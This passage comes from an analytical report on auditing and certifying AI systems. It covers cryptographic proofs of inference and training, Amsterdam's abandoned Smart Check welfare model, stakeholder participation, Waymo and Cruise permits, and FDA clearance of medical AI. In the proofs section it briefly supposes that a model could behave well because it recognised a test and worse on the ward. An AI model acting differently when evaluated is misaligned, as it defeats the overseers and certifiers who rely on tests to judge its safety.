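FlashProve's standard proof also covers only one token of a reply. An optional setting checks every token, but against a looser criterion. Solberg points out that FlashProve would accept a reply that someone had cut short as valid, which could matter if the missing sentence was a warning. He has a competing system to promote, but Infobae and Ticong describe similar limits based on Anthropic's documents. Anthropic calls FlashProve a research prototype and, according to Ticong, has not announced plans to build it into its Claude services.

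### Proofs about training

The careful certificate for the triage tool stated that the developer had not trained it on the test visits. The certifier could establish this only from the developer's records. In principle, a proof could provide stronger evidence. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) describes ZkAudit, a system in which the developer publishes fingerprints of its training data and of the finished weights, and proves that training on those data produced those weights. An auditor can then ask a question about the hidden data or model and get an answer with a proof.

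The researchers tried this on small image classifiers and a film recommender. For one kind of image classifier, proving a single training step on a single picture took between 48 and 328 seconds, depending on the precision, and checking it took a hundredth of a second. They estimated these costs for different audits:

- Finding out whether the recommender had pushed a particular film down the rankings cost between $0.42 and $10.59, depending on the precision required.
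- Comparing about 1,000 flower photographs in the training data with a copyright holder's picture cost $108. A certifier could use the same method to look for test visits in the triage tool's training data.
- Training the recommender twice, to see how a change would have affected its recommendations, cost $8,456.

This method is still far from working on large language models. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes training as orders of magnitude more complex to prove than running a finished model. ZkAudit also can't verify the quality of the training data. If someone had tampered with the data beforehand, the developer could still truthfully prove that it had trained the model on them.

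### What a valid proof leaves open

A proof establishes that a stated test on a stated model gave a stated result, and South and colleagues acknowledge that it "is only as useful as the evaluation itself". If the hospital records made asthma look protective, a valid proof would confirm the misleading score. If the model behaved well because it recognised the test, it might behave worse on the ward, even though the hospital received exactly the model that the certifier tested. A developer could also test twenty versions and publish only the proof for the best one, unless the test data stay secret and the log records every attempt.

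The highest assurance level requires an audit that doesn't depend on the company's honesty, and these methods could meet part of that requirement. But a company can prove which model its customers use while running a more dangerous one only internally, where outsiders may be unable to publish what they find.

Hardly anyone can judge such a proof by reading it, but running the check is much easier. A hospital association, a newspaper or a rival developer could download FlashProve's checking program and test the same proof on an ordinary computer, without the developer's permission. They would still depend on experts to confirm that the program works correctly. The FlashProve team released two checking programs, one built with software for verifying mathematical proofs, and the two agreed on every test. But according to Help Net Security, the team doesn't guarantee that its paper, formal mathematics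 and working code match, and someone has to compare them by hand.

Patients would therefore still rely on experts, but any competent sceptic could check a published proof and expose a false claim about which model ran, and the experts who vouch for the proof would know this. Readers of METR's redacted report on Anthropic, by contrast, had to take METR's word for the missing evidence.

It is much less clear whether patients would find this reassuring. South, Schnabl, Waiwitlikhit and their colleagues measured speed, cost and accuracy, but did not test whether a proof makes anyone more willing to rely on a model. The evidence from election audits is discouraging, because many voters lost confidence when they learned how few ballots a sound audit needs. A patient may well care less about a one-in-10²⁵ chance of error than about whether an organisation she has heard of checked the proof and confirmed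 that it matches the tool her nurse is using.

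## How affected groups and other stakeholders take part

The patient, the nurse and the hospital all rely on the triage tool's certificate, but for different decisions. Certifiers tend to write for the buyer, who pays for the tool and can ask questions. The people a system judges could help correct this by taking part in the audit or design. But officials can consult them at length and still ignore their main objection, as Amsterdam did with a model for checking welfare applications.

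### What each audience needs

| Audience | What they decide | What they need to know about the triage tool |
|---|---|---|
| People the tool judges | Whether to accept a rating or challenge it | How often it misses people like them, which facts about them it used, and who can overrule it |
| Users, such as nurses | When to overrule it | The kinds of case it tends to get wrong |
| Business buyers, such as hospitals | Whether to buy it | How it performs on local patients, and who pays if it fails |
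| Insurers | What premium to charge | How often mistakes lead to claims, how large the claims are, and whether many could come at once |
| Regulators | Whether to allow, restrict or withdraw it | The full test records, with a right to repeat the tests |
| Foreign governments | Whether to accept another country's certificate | Whether the criteria match their own law, and evidence they can check without trusting the other government |

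A certifier could meet most of these needs by publishing several summaries of the same evidence. People subject to a decision may also want information that no certificate contains. Kersing's doctoral thesis (2026) quotes a Dutch citizen called Ceylan on what people on welfare need from their municipality. Ceylan's first demand is that they can see everything the municipality holds about them, including files, notifications and notes.

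An audit can suit the buyer of an AI system better than the people the system judges. For example, HireVue, which screens job applicants for employers, hired the consultancy ORCAA to audit it, and ORCAA examined documents and interviewed people inside and outside the company. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022) reports that critics accused HireVue of misrepresenting the results and that the company put the final report behind a non-disclosure agreement. An employer can sign the agreement, read the report and feel reassured about the purchase. But an applicant with a stammer may want to know whether the software marks her down for pauses, and she can't use a report that she isn't allowed to discuss with a lawyer or a journalist.

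### Smart Check and its safeguards

Amsterdam had good reason to be careful with welfare algorithms. In a national scandal over childcare benefits, the Dutch government used an algorithm to build risk profiles, and officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021. Amsterdam had started designing its own model, Smart Check, in 2019. The investigative group Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw later examined the project with unusual access to the model and its makers. Their main account is Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

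Smart Check was meant to replace the caseworker who first reviews a welfare application and decides whether investigators should examine it. Investigators can demand bank records and visit homes unannounced. More than half of their investigations of applications found no wrongdoing. Amsterdam wanted fewer investigations and a larger share that found errors. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) adds that the main aim was to keep people out of debt, since anyone who receives too much has to pay it back.

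Amsterdam took nearly every precaution that experts recommend. It chose a readable type of model, so opacity cannot explain the later failure. The model scored applicants on 15 characteristics, such as their assets and earlier benefits, and left out gender, nationality and postcode. The city assessed the effects on privacy and human rights, trained staff not to defer to the model, and left the final decision to people. Its data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project.

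In the autumn of 2021, city staff presented the plan to the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 people, including welfare recipients and their advocates. "We wanted to know, is it to my advantage or disadvantage?" one member, Anke van der Vliet, told journalists. After two more meetings, the council advised the city in March 2022 to stop. It argued that only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent, so running everyone's personal data through a model was disproportionate. It also objected to particular variables, including age. The city removed age and some other variables but continued with the plan.

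### What the tests and the pilot found

In 2022 the city ran the model on recent applications, and investigators checked the ones it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these figures for the original model:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
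| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model flagged non-Dutch applicants far more often, but a larger share of those flags were correct, so whether it was unfair to them depends on the measure. The city chose the measure in the second row because needless investigations hurt the people investigated. By that measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30 per cent worse off. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one.

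The team then gave less weight in training to past cases in which people with non-Western nationalities had made real errors, and more weight to similar cases among Western nationals. This closed the gap the city was measuring but widened the one in the third row. In internal tests the new model was also 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers, so the city tried it on nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023.

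In the pilot, the bias reversed. Dutch applicants were now more likely than others to be wrongly flagged, and women were 22 per cent more likely than men. Smart Check also sent more people to investigators than before, and was hardly better than caseworkers at identifying who should be investigated.

The city gave a more favourable summary on Open Research Amsterdam, a municipal website, reporting that the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false alarms, while the bias analysis was inconclusive. The two accounts of bias may be compatible. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 120 women and 98 men (counts invented to match the 22 per cent). Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in nine, so the city couldn't have been sure whether the model discriminated.

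The accounts conflict on performance. The journalists published their code and summary figures, so outsiders can check the calculations. However, European data protection law prevented the city from giving the journalists individual records. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* explains that they instead sent their tests to city officials, who ran them on the real data and returned the totals. This is a promising way to audit private records, but it requires trusting whoever runs the tests, and the city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results.

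In late November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible, stopped the project because he could not rule out discrimination. The city council agreed the following April. By then the city had spent an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. Some staff had wanted another year to improve the model.

### What Amsterdam's experience shows about testing

Part of the failure came from a mismatch between training and use. More than half of the past cases used for training had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 per cent of people. A model trained on such cases will tend to flag too many people. Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could easily have fixed this by requiring a higher score before flagging someone, but finds the reversal of the bias harder to explain.

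The researcher Hilde Weerts argues in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination* that people can only really determine discrimination once it has occurred. That is slightly too strong, since Amsterdam found its first bias in a trial that affected nobody, but the second bias appeared only in real use, after the model had passed. Even an honest certificate issued in early 2023, based on the corrected results, would have been wrong within months. A small pilot that someone was willing to end protected applicants better than any earlier approval.

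Ending the pilot didn't make the process fair, because the city went back to its caseworkers, who by its own analysis were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, called this "a bit like no decision". He has a point, because the city held the model to a standard that its own staff did not meet. Still, a biased model affects more people than any one biased caseworker because it screens every application.

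The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the government's public entry for Smart Check, marks the model as out of use. But the version last edited in September 2025 leaves out the pilot's results and still lists more equal treatment and better accuracy than staff among the model's advantages.

### Consultation without a say over the purpose

The Participation Council influenced which variables went into Smart Check but not whether the city built it. Its members' main advice was to stop the project, which the city did 20 months later for its own reasons. Open Research Amsterdam says citizen participation played a crucial role. That is true of the choice of variables, but a reader could easily conclude that welfare recipients had helped to shape a project they had rejected.

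Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the council would ever have approved, because he thought its members were too emotional about the benefits system and feared another scandal. He may be right that they were bound to refuse, but in that case the city could not have gained their consent through the meetings, and it should have told them that it only wanted advice on the design. Their fear of discrimination also turned out to be reasonable.

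If the city had opened the purpose to discussion, it might have ended up with a different project. Advocates wanted the city to deal with rising living costs and the burden of documenting every change in a person's life. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, asked why it didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had never applied. Such a model could use much of the same data, and its mistakes would be less frightening because a wrongly flagged person would get an unnecessary letter instead of an investigation.

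Elected politicians also had little say over the purpose of Smart Check. City councillors learned about it in March 2023, the month the city planned to start the pilot. One of them, Elisabeth IJmker, felt that officials were informing the council rather than asking it to vote.

### How often auditors and developers involve those affected

Costanza-Chock and colleagues studied the wider AI auditing field. They identified 438 people at 189 organisations involved in AI auditing, interviewed 10 leading figures, and received 152 survey responses, 56 of them from people who had taken part in an audit. They recommend, among other things, that audits directly involve the people most likely to be harmed by AI systems.

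In practice, Sasha Costanza-Chock told Marketplace, only half of auditors check whether a company gives people a way to report harm, for example when screening software unfairly denies someone a home. That figure comes from a small sample that may not represent the field. Checking for a complaints channel also requires much less than giving affected people a part in the audit.

Lack of will is only part of the reason that audits leave out affected people. In interviews for *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (2024), auditors recognised that they needed to talk to those affected to find all the harms, but they didn't necessarily have the tools to do it. A framework that Kim and colleagues tested on a housing tool could help. It provides interview questions for every group from the organisation's leaders to the communities its AI affects.

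Developers consult people too, though not usually to share power with them. Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025), in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, surveyed 130 AI practitioners and found that the main reasons for involving outsiders were commercial, such as customer value and legal compliance. They also found that commercial interests could conflict with the wider involvement that guidance on responsible AI recommends, which discouraged companies from attempting it. University researchers do not necessarily share power either. Most of the 80 research articles in a review the paper cites described involving people without letting them influence a project's core objectives.

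Affected people and their allies can also investigate without an invitation. Twitter users noticed that the site's software cropped photographs in a biased way, and in 2021 the company released the code and paid prizes to people who demonstrated further harms. The newsroom ProPublica showed that a tool for predicting reoffending wrongly labelled Black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) describes audits by researchers and civil society as vital to any European audit system. These auditors don't depend on the company for fees, but they usually see much less of the system than auditors the company hires.

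### People who designed an algorithm themselves

In *WeBuildAI* (2019), Min Kyung Lee and colleagues gave participants a much larger role than the council in Amsterdam did. They worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity whose volunteers take surplus food from shops and other donors to organisations that feed people. The nearest organisation may not be the neediest, so donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and the charity's staff all helped design an algorithm for deciding who gets each delivery.

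Each participant compared pairs of possible recipients that differed in features such as distance, local poverty and how recently they had received food. Software used these choices to build a model of that person's preferences. Participants could also write their own scoring rule and choose whichever of the two represented them better. For every new donation, each participant's model ranked the possible recipients, and the ranking counted as that participant's vote.

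The vote used a *Borda count*, which gives points for each place in a ranking. Suppose there are five models and three possible recipients, with two points for first place, one for second and none for third. Three models rank them A, B, C, and two rank them B, C, A. A gets six points, B gets seven and C gets two. Although most models put A first, B wins because no model ranks it last.

Participants felt that the models represented their views, and they came to see the allocation as fairer. In a comparison with past donations, the algorithm also sent more food to needier areas than the staff had. These results are encouraging, but the participants were few and were judging something they had built. They also agreed on the purpose, since all of them wanted the food to reach people. The same method could have let welfare recipients in Amsterdam choose Smart Check's variables, but it would not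 have let them vote against being scored.

### Whether participation persuades everyone else

Most people will never sit on a panel, so a panel's effect on people outside it matters more for public acceptance. Some of the best evidence comes from politics. In *Can the use of minipublics backfire?* (2023), Lisa van Dijk and Jonas Lefevere gave about 3,100 Belgians different accounts of how a government had made a decision. Political support was higher when the government consulted a citizens' panel and adopted all its recommendations than when elected politicians decided alone, but it was lower when the government consulted a panel and did not adopt its recommendations.

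The participants were responding to a description, and people may react differently to an AI system than to a government policy. Still, the result gives developers and officials a self-interested reason not to consult people they intend to ignore. It is in some tension with the laboratory finding that people like being heard even when it changes nothing, possibly because those who take part get the experience of speaking, while others see only whether their input was taken into account.

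### Objections to participation and some answers

**Participants may not represent the people affected.** Advocates who volunteer for a welfare council are probably angrier and better informed about the system than most recipients. Random selection helps if the organisers draw from the right group. About 35,000 of Amsterdam's roughly 930,000 residents were on welfare at the end of 2024, so a panel of 15 drawn from the whole city would have no recipients more than half the time. Even a draw from current recipients would leave out applicants the city had turned away. People who are selected but are ill or work irregular hours may also have to decline unless the organisers pay them and cover childcare.

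Often, professionals speak for those affected instead. El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues (2023) wrote the advice of a 2023 commission on algorithmic profiling of welfare recipients. Its members were two people from ombudsman's offices, an alderman and two academics. Ombudsmen hear many complaints and may understand the system's failures better than any single recipient, but nobody served on the commission as someone who might be profiled.

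Affected groups can make useful judgments about an AI system even if they lack technical knowledge. The Participation Council could not have audited Smart Check's code, but it could see that treating age as a sign of fraud was objectionable, and it could ask whether the whole scheme was worthwhile. Once someone has explained the three measures of bias, choosing between them takes no programming skill, and people who have been through a needless investigation know the harm it does.

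For harder questions, participants need an expert who works for them. The European Commission gives its citizen panels a facilitation team and has them work in groups of about 12, according to Open Research Amsterdam's *Citizen panel*. Facilitators keep a discussion going, but they don't check a developer's claims. Giving the council as much for its own adviser as Amsterdam paid Deloitte would have raised the project's estimated cost by about 7 per cent. The council would have to choose the adviser, for the same reasons that a developer shouldn't choose its certifier.

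**Organisers may use panels to give the appearance of approval.** This is the most serious objection, because better selection and better advice make a panel's apparent endorsement more useful to an organisation that ignores the advice. Publishing the panel's advice in full, next to the organisation's answer to each point, makes misrepresentation harder. Consulting people before anyone writes code or signs contracts also helps. According to Open Research Amsterdam, the city held ten dialogues with citizens and others for its general vision on AI. But people who agree on broad values can still disagree about whether to score welfare applicants.

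Giving the panel power to stop a project would resolve the issue, but fifteen unelected people could then block a system that would have helped thousands, or preserve a human process that is worse. A weaker power would avoid most of this risk. If the panel objected to a project's purpose, the project would pause until elected representatives had read the objection and voted in public. In Amsterdam, that vote would have taken place in the spring of 2022, before the city had tested the model on recent applications and a year before the pilot.

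## What happened with driverless cars and medical AI

Amsterdam tried Smart Check on about 1,600 welfare applications before abandoning it, but driverless taxis carry hundreds of thousands of passengers a week, and American regulators have cleared well over a thousand medical devices that use AI. Nobody can fully explain how most of these systems reach their decisions, so the two fields offer a rare chance to compare approval, safety and acceptance over several years, which have not always risen and fallen together.

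### What a California permit certifies

A company that wants to sell driverless rides in California needs permission from two state agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether the cars may use public roads. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether the company may carry passengers and charge them, as CPUC (2026) explains in a letter approving a request from Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet.

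The DMV issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment. Under rules it approved in April 2026, a company must submit a structured safety case and complete 50,000 test miles at each testing stage (500,000 for heavy trucks), according to Fredly (2026), in *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*. An analysis for the California State Assembly counted 36 companies with permits to test with a driver, but only six that had ever received a permit to test without one.

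The DMV mostly judges the company's evidence and doesn't give the cars its own driving test. Much of that evidence consists of the company's own statements. For instance, to deploy its cars under the older rules, a manufacturer had to certify that it had tested them and was satisfied that they were safe. In the ISO/IEC vocabulary, this is a declaration, although here a public agency can reject it.

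Meeting the mileage requirement proves little by itself. Driving 50,000 miles without a crash would show only that the crash rate was below about 60 per million miles, while human drivers in Waymo's cities have fewer than four injury crashes per million. The requirement can rule out a terrible system, but stronger evidence of safety has to come from the safety case.

### Where the 275 million miles come from

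Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the RAND Corporation, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to prove themselves by driving alone. American drivers killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. By the rule of three, *n* miles without a death put the fatality rate below about 3/*n*. Setting that ceiling to the human rate gives the distance:

*n* ≈ 3 ÷ 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

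To show that its fatality rate is no higher than that of human drivers, a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years, or 275 million miles, without a fatal crash. A single fatal crash would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Measuring a fatality rate close to the human one to within 20 per cent would take the fleet 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years. Regulators can't wait for that proof, so they have to approve the cars on weaker evidence and keep counting deaths afterwards.

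By June 2026 Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without anyone at the wheel, almost exactly Kalra and Paddock's figure, but its cars had been involved in fatal crashes. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in one of the others. The Waymo was not at fault, but the human fatality rate that Kalra and Paddock used also counts deaths regardless of fault. That rate covers every kind of road, whereas Waymo drives mostly on city streets. Waymo says it still has too few miles for a statistically meaningful comparison of fatal crashes.

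### Waymo's record and who checked it

Less severe crashes are common enough to compare. Waymo publishes these rates for its driverless miles up to June 2026:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone seriously injured or killed | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Anyone injured | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

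The first row represents about 3 Waymo crashes, compared with about 58 expected from human drivers. The human benchmark comes from police reports in the same areas, excluding freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most. Waymo also adjusted the human injury rate upward because drivers don't report about 32 per cent of injury crashes to the police. This correction is reasonable but uncertain. Without it, the 82 per cent in the second row would be about 74 per cent.

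The benchmark includes drunk drivers, exhausted drivers and people in old cars. It is the right comparison for judging how robotaxis will affect a city's streets. Waymo's advantage over a sober, attentive driver in a new car would be smaller, and its figures don't show how large that advantage would be.

Waymo's own researchers produced these numbers, using a method from peer-reviewed papers such as Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*. Anyone can download the underlying data. The crash reports go to the federal road-safety regulator, NHTSA, which can act against a company that leaves some out.

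The best outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund. Its researchers took the federal crash reports for 2021 to 2024, removed duplicates, and kept only the crashes that an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's crash rate was 68 per cent lower than the human rate, based on 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless miles. Its injury crash rate was 81 per cent lower, very close to Waymo's own figure.

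The two analyses agree less closely on individual cities. In San Francisco, IIHS found only 35 per cent fewer crashes, while Waymo reports 90 per cent fewer injury crashes. The analyses count different crashes over different years and adjust for location differently, so both figures could be right, but with a gap this large, neither should be quoted as the definitive measure of a Waymo's safety. IIHS also depended on Waymo for the mileage. Other companies don't publish their mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates.

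Insurance claims are another measure of safety, one that focuses on crashes for which somebody holds Waymo responsible. *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?*, by Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues, examined claims over 25.3 million miles. According to Human Progress, Waymo had 9 claims for property damage and 2 for injuries, where human drivers would have had 78 and 26. Waymo's advantage was nearly as large when the researchers compared it only with recent car models. Two injury claims is a small number, but even allowing for chance, the reduction in injury claims is probably at least 70 per cent. The study isn't independent, because Waymo conducted it jointly with the reinsurer Swiss Re, though insurers have a financial incentive to assess claims accurately.

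Waymo has also hired TÜV SÜD, a different company from the one that certified PIP's breast implants, to audit how it manages its safety case and its remote assistance staff. According to Waymo (2025), the auditors read policies, interviewed employees, spent several days on site and confirmed that both programmes followed industry guidance. They audited procedures, so their findings don't add much to the crash data, which measure the safety that the procedures are meant to achieve.

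### Three cars in a construction zone

On 5 November 2026, three driverless Waymos drove into a closed construction zone on a freeway south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to get past police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic. On 11 November, California's DMV banned Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its cars an "imminent hazard to public safety", and the company stopped freeway rides in every other market (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*).

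Waymo had already paused freeway rides in May after intrusions like these two, and recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June to fix the software, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. A separate fix seems to have failed too. NHTSA is investigating why Waymos kept passing stopped school buses, mostly after the company had reported the problem solved (Khaleej Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026).

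Waymo correctly pointed out that the construction-zone incident caused no injuries or collisions. But the crash table doesn't capture this kind of danger, because a car that drives past workers at speed affects the crash rate only if it hits one of them. The table also leaves out freeways, because Waymo has driven too little on them. The incident involved three cars, as one would expect when every car in a fleet runs the same software.

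A system can be much safer than human drivers on average and still have a fault that few of them have. I think the DMV handled this sensibly by narrowing the permit to roads where the evidence was good and asking for proof that the fault was fixed before widening the permit again. With a certificate that could only be valid or withdrawn, the DMV would have had to make a worse choice.

### How Cruise lost its permits

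Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, fared much worse. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked, hit her and stopped. Then it tried to pull over with the woman still underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise met the DMV the next day and played a video of the crash. The DMV said the footage it saw ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned about the dragging from another agency. It received the full video ten days after the meeting. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing, saying the cars were unsafe and the company had misrepresented safety information.

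Cruise insisted that it had shown regulators the whole video. A law firm it hired concluded in January 2024 that employees had meant to show all of it, and that a bad internet connection had probably interfered. But the employees knew that the car had dragged the pedestrian and didn't mention it. They relied on the video to show the dragging, which the regulators may not have been able to see.

It is hard to tell whether Cruise lost its permits because of the October crash or because of the concealment. In August 2023, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, the DMV asked the company to halve its fleet but left its permits in place. That case is only a partial comparison, because the October injuries were much worse. The concealment mattered because Cruise left out the footage that counted against its own system. The missing footage showed the dragging, which was entirely the Cruise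 car's fault, while the first impact was largely another driver's.

I suspect candour would have saved the company, though it might still have lost its permits that month. Three government penalties followed, all for incomplete or misleading reports, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

On 10 August 2023 the Public Utilities Commission let both Waymo and Cruise charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. Passengers could not have told from the permits that Cruise's cars crashed about four times as often as Waymo's. Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, found that Waymo had 14 crashes per million driverless miles in the city, slightly fewer than human Uber drivers, while Cruise had around 60. The numbers are small (44 Cruise crashes in all) and include minor bumps,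 and Cruise's own data on human ride-hail drivers suggested a higher human crash rate than Uber's.

### Why trust is easier to lose

Cruise seems to fit a pattern that the psychologist Paul Slovic called the *asymmetry principle*, in which bad news affects trust much more than good news does. In *Perceived Risk, Trust, and Democracy* (1993), he asked 103 students to imagine 45 pieces of news about a nuclear power plant near their home and rate how much each would raise or lower their trust in its managers. Falsified records and covered-up problems were among the most damaging items. The only item that raised trust substantially was a board of local people with legal authority to close the plant.

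He suggested several reasons. Bad events are specific and visible, but a good event is often just the absence of an accident, which nobody reports. People also find bad news more believable than good news. And someone who distrusts an institution avoids it, so she never has the experiences that might change her mind.

Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004) later repeated the exercise with 396 people in Britain, using news about genetically modified food, and found a more complicated pattern. People who already had firm views interpreted the news to fit those views, whether it was good or bad. Bad news had a greater effect than good news mainly among people with moderate views.

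Trust in driverless cars in general didn't collapse after the Cruise crash. AAA, the American motorists' federation, asks drivers every year whether they are afraid of fully self-driving vehicles. In early 2023, before the crash, 68 per cent said they were, compared with 66 per cent a year later and 61 per cent in 2025. Perhaps trust was already too low to fall much further. But it looks as if the public, or at least the DMV, blamed Cruise and not the technology, which is what O'Neill would have wanted.

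### Riders and everyone else

In the same 2025 survey, only 13 per cent of drivers said they would trust a self-driving vehicle to carry them. Waymo's weekly rides grew from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. Waymo later reported more than 450,000 a week to the California regulator.

These figures are consistent. Even if 450,000 different people took those rides, they would be fewer than one in 500 American adults, so ridership could double several times while most of the country remained unpersuaded. J.D. Power found in 2025 that people who had ridden in a robotaxi reported far more confidence in the technology than people who hadn't. But riders chose to ride, so some of the gap must exist because people who already trusted the cars were more likely to try them.

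Some evidence suggests that riding in an automated car increases trust. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2018) gave 300 Chinese students their first trip in one, and their trust was higher afterwards. The study had no control group and a safety driver was present, so the result is suggestive at best.

A pleasant ride is also poor evidence of safety. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles. At that rate, a passenger who took a five-mile trip every day for a century would probably never be in an injury crash. The crash data support trusting Waymo, but ten smooth trips are too few to justify that trust. The construction workers on the freeway are exposed to the risk without having chosen to ride.

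### How medical AI gets cleared

In medicine, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) takes the place of the DMV. The riskiest devices need *premarket approval*, for which the company must show that the device itself is safe and effective. A new kind of device with moderate risk can go through a process called *De Novo*. Almost all AI devices take a third and easier route, known as *510(k)* after a section of the law:

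1. The company picks a similar device that is already legally on the market, the *predicate*.
2. It shows that the new device has the same intended use.
3. It shows either that the technology is the same or that the differences raise no new kinds of safety question, and that the new device is at least as safe and effective.

If the FDA agrees that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, it "clears" the device. For software that reads scans, the evidence is often a test on stored images that experts have labelled. Companies seldom need a trial that follows patients.

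The obvious weakness is that a device can only be as good as the one it resembles. The next company can use the new device as its own predicate, and small differences can add up over successive devices, as they can over a series of software updates. Muehlematter and colleagues (2023) traced these chains of predicates and found that more than a third of the AI devices they studied led back to a device without AI.

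Eric Wu, James Zou and colleagues (2021) examined the FDA's public summaries for 130 medical AI devices and found that 126 had been tested only retrospectively, on data collected earlier. The summaries for 93 of the 130 did not mention testing at more than one site. Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues (2024) searched for published clinical validation of 521 devices and found none for 43 per cent, while only 22 devices had a randomised trial.

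Companies can show the FDA data that they never publish, so a lack of publications doesn't prove a lack of evidence. A randomised trial of every program that measures a tumour would also waste money if a doctor checks the measurement anyway. Some companies have produced better evidence without running a trial of outcomes. IDx-DR, which detects diabetic eye disease without a specialist, got through the FDA's De Novo process in 2018 after a study of about 900 patients in ordinary clinics. But the label doesn't show patients how much evidence a device has. To most of them, "cleared" and "approved" surely sound the same, and the clinic experiment by Bracic and colleagues tested FDA approval, which is more than most AI devices have.

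### The MASAI trial

The Swedish MASAI trial is an example of stronger evidence. In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, Kristina Lång of Lund University and her colleagues randomly assigned about 106,000 women to either this standard screening or screening with AI support. In the AI group, a program scored each mammogram for risk. One radiologist read the lower-risk mammograms and two read those with the highest scores, using the program's marks as an aid.

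The researchers then waited two years to count *interval cancers*, which turn up between one screening and the next. Some are cancers that the screening missed, so the count would expose a system that had only seemed to work well at the time of screening. They published the final results in *The Lancet* in January 2026.

| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
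| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

False alarms were about equally common in both groups, and the AI group needed 44 per cent fewer readings by radiologists.

Reports that AI cut interval cancers by 12 per cent go further than the trial's evidence. The true effect could plausibly be anything from a 35 per cent reduction to an 18 per cent increase. The researchers set out to show that AI support was no more than 20 per cent worse, and they did. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but only 11 fewer appeared afterwards. Some of the extra cancers may be slow-growing ones caught early, which would show up as a benefit in later years, and some might never have harmed anyone. It is too early to tell, and the trial didn't measure deaths.

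Even so, this shows whether patients do better or worse when clinicians use the AI, which past records could not show for the triage tool. The result applies to one program in one country, with a radiologist looking at every scan.

### Whether evidence persuades patients

Some patients seem to care about trials like this. In a 2023 experiment by Christopher Robertson and colleagues, 2,472 Americans imagined choosing between a human specialist and an AI clinic for a diagnosis, and 47 per cent chose the AI. Hearing from their family doctor that the AI had proven more accurate raised the odds of choosing it by about half, roughly equivalent to a rise from 45 to 55 per cent. Being told that the AI was the established choice also raised the odds, but by less.

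That fits the result from Bracic and colleagues, where better performance moved people about three times as much as FDA approval. Neither experiment tested how people would respond to the results of an actual trial, with their margins of error. The message in Robertson's experiment was also simpler than any claim MASAI could support, and it came from a doctor whom the patient presumably trusted. I suspect the doctor matters a good deal, because most women will never read *The Lancet* but their radiologist might.

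### What general-purpose AI lacks

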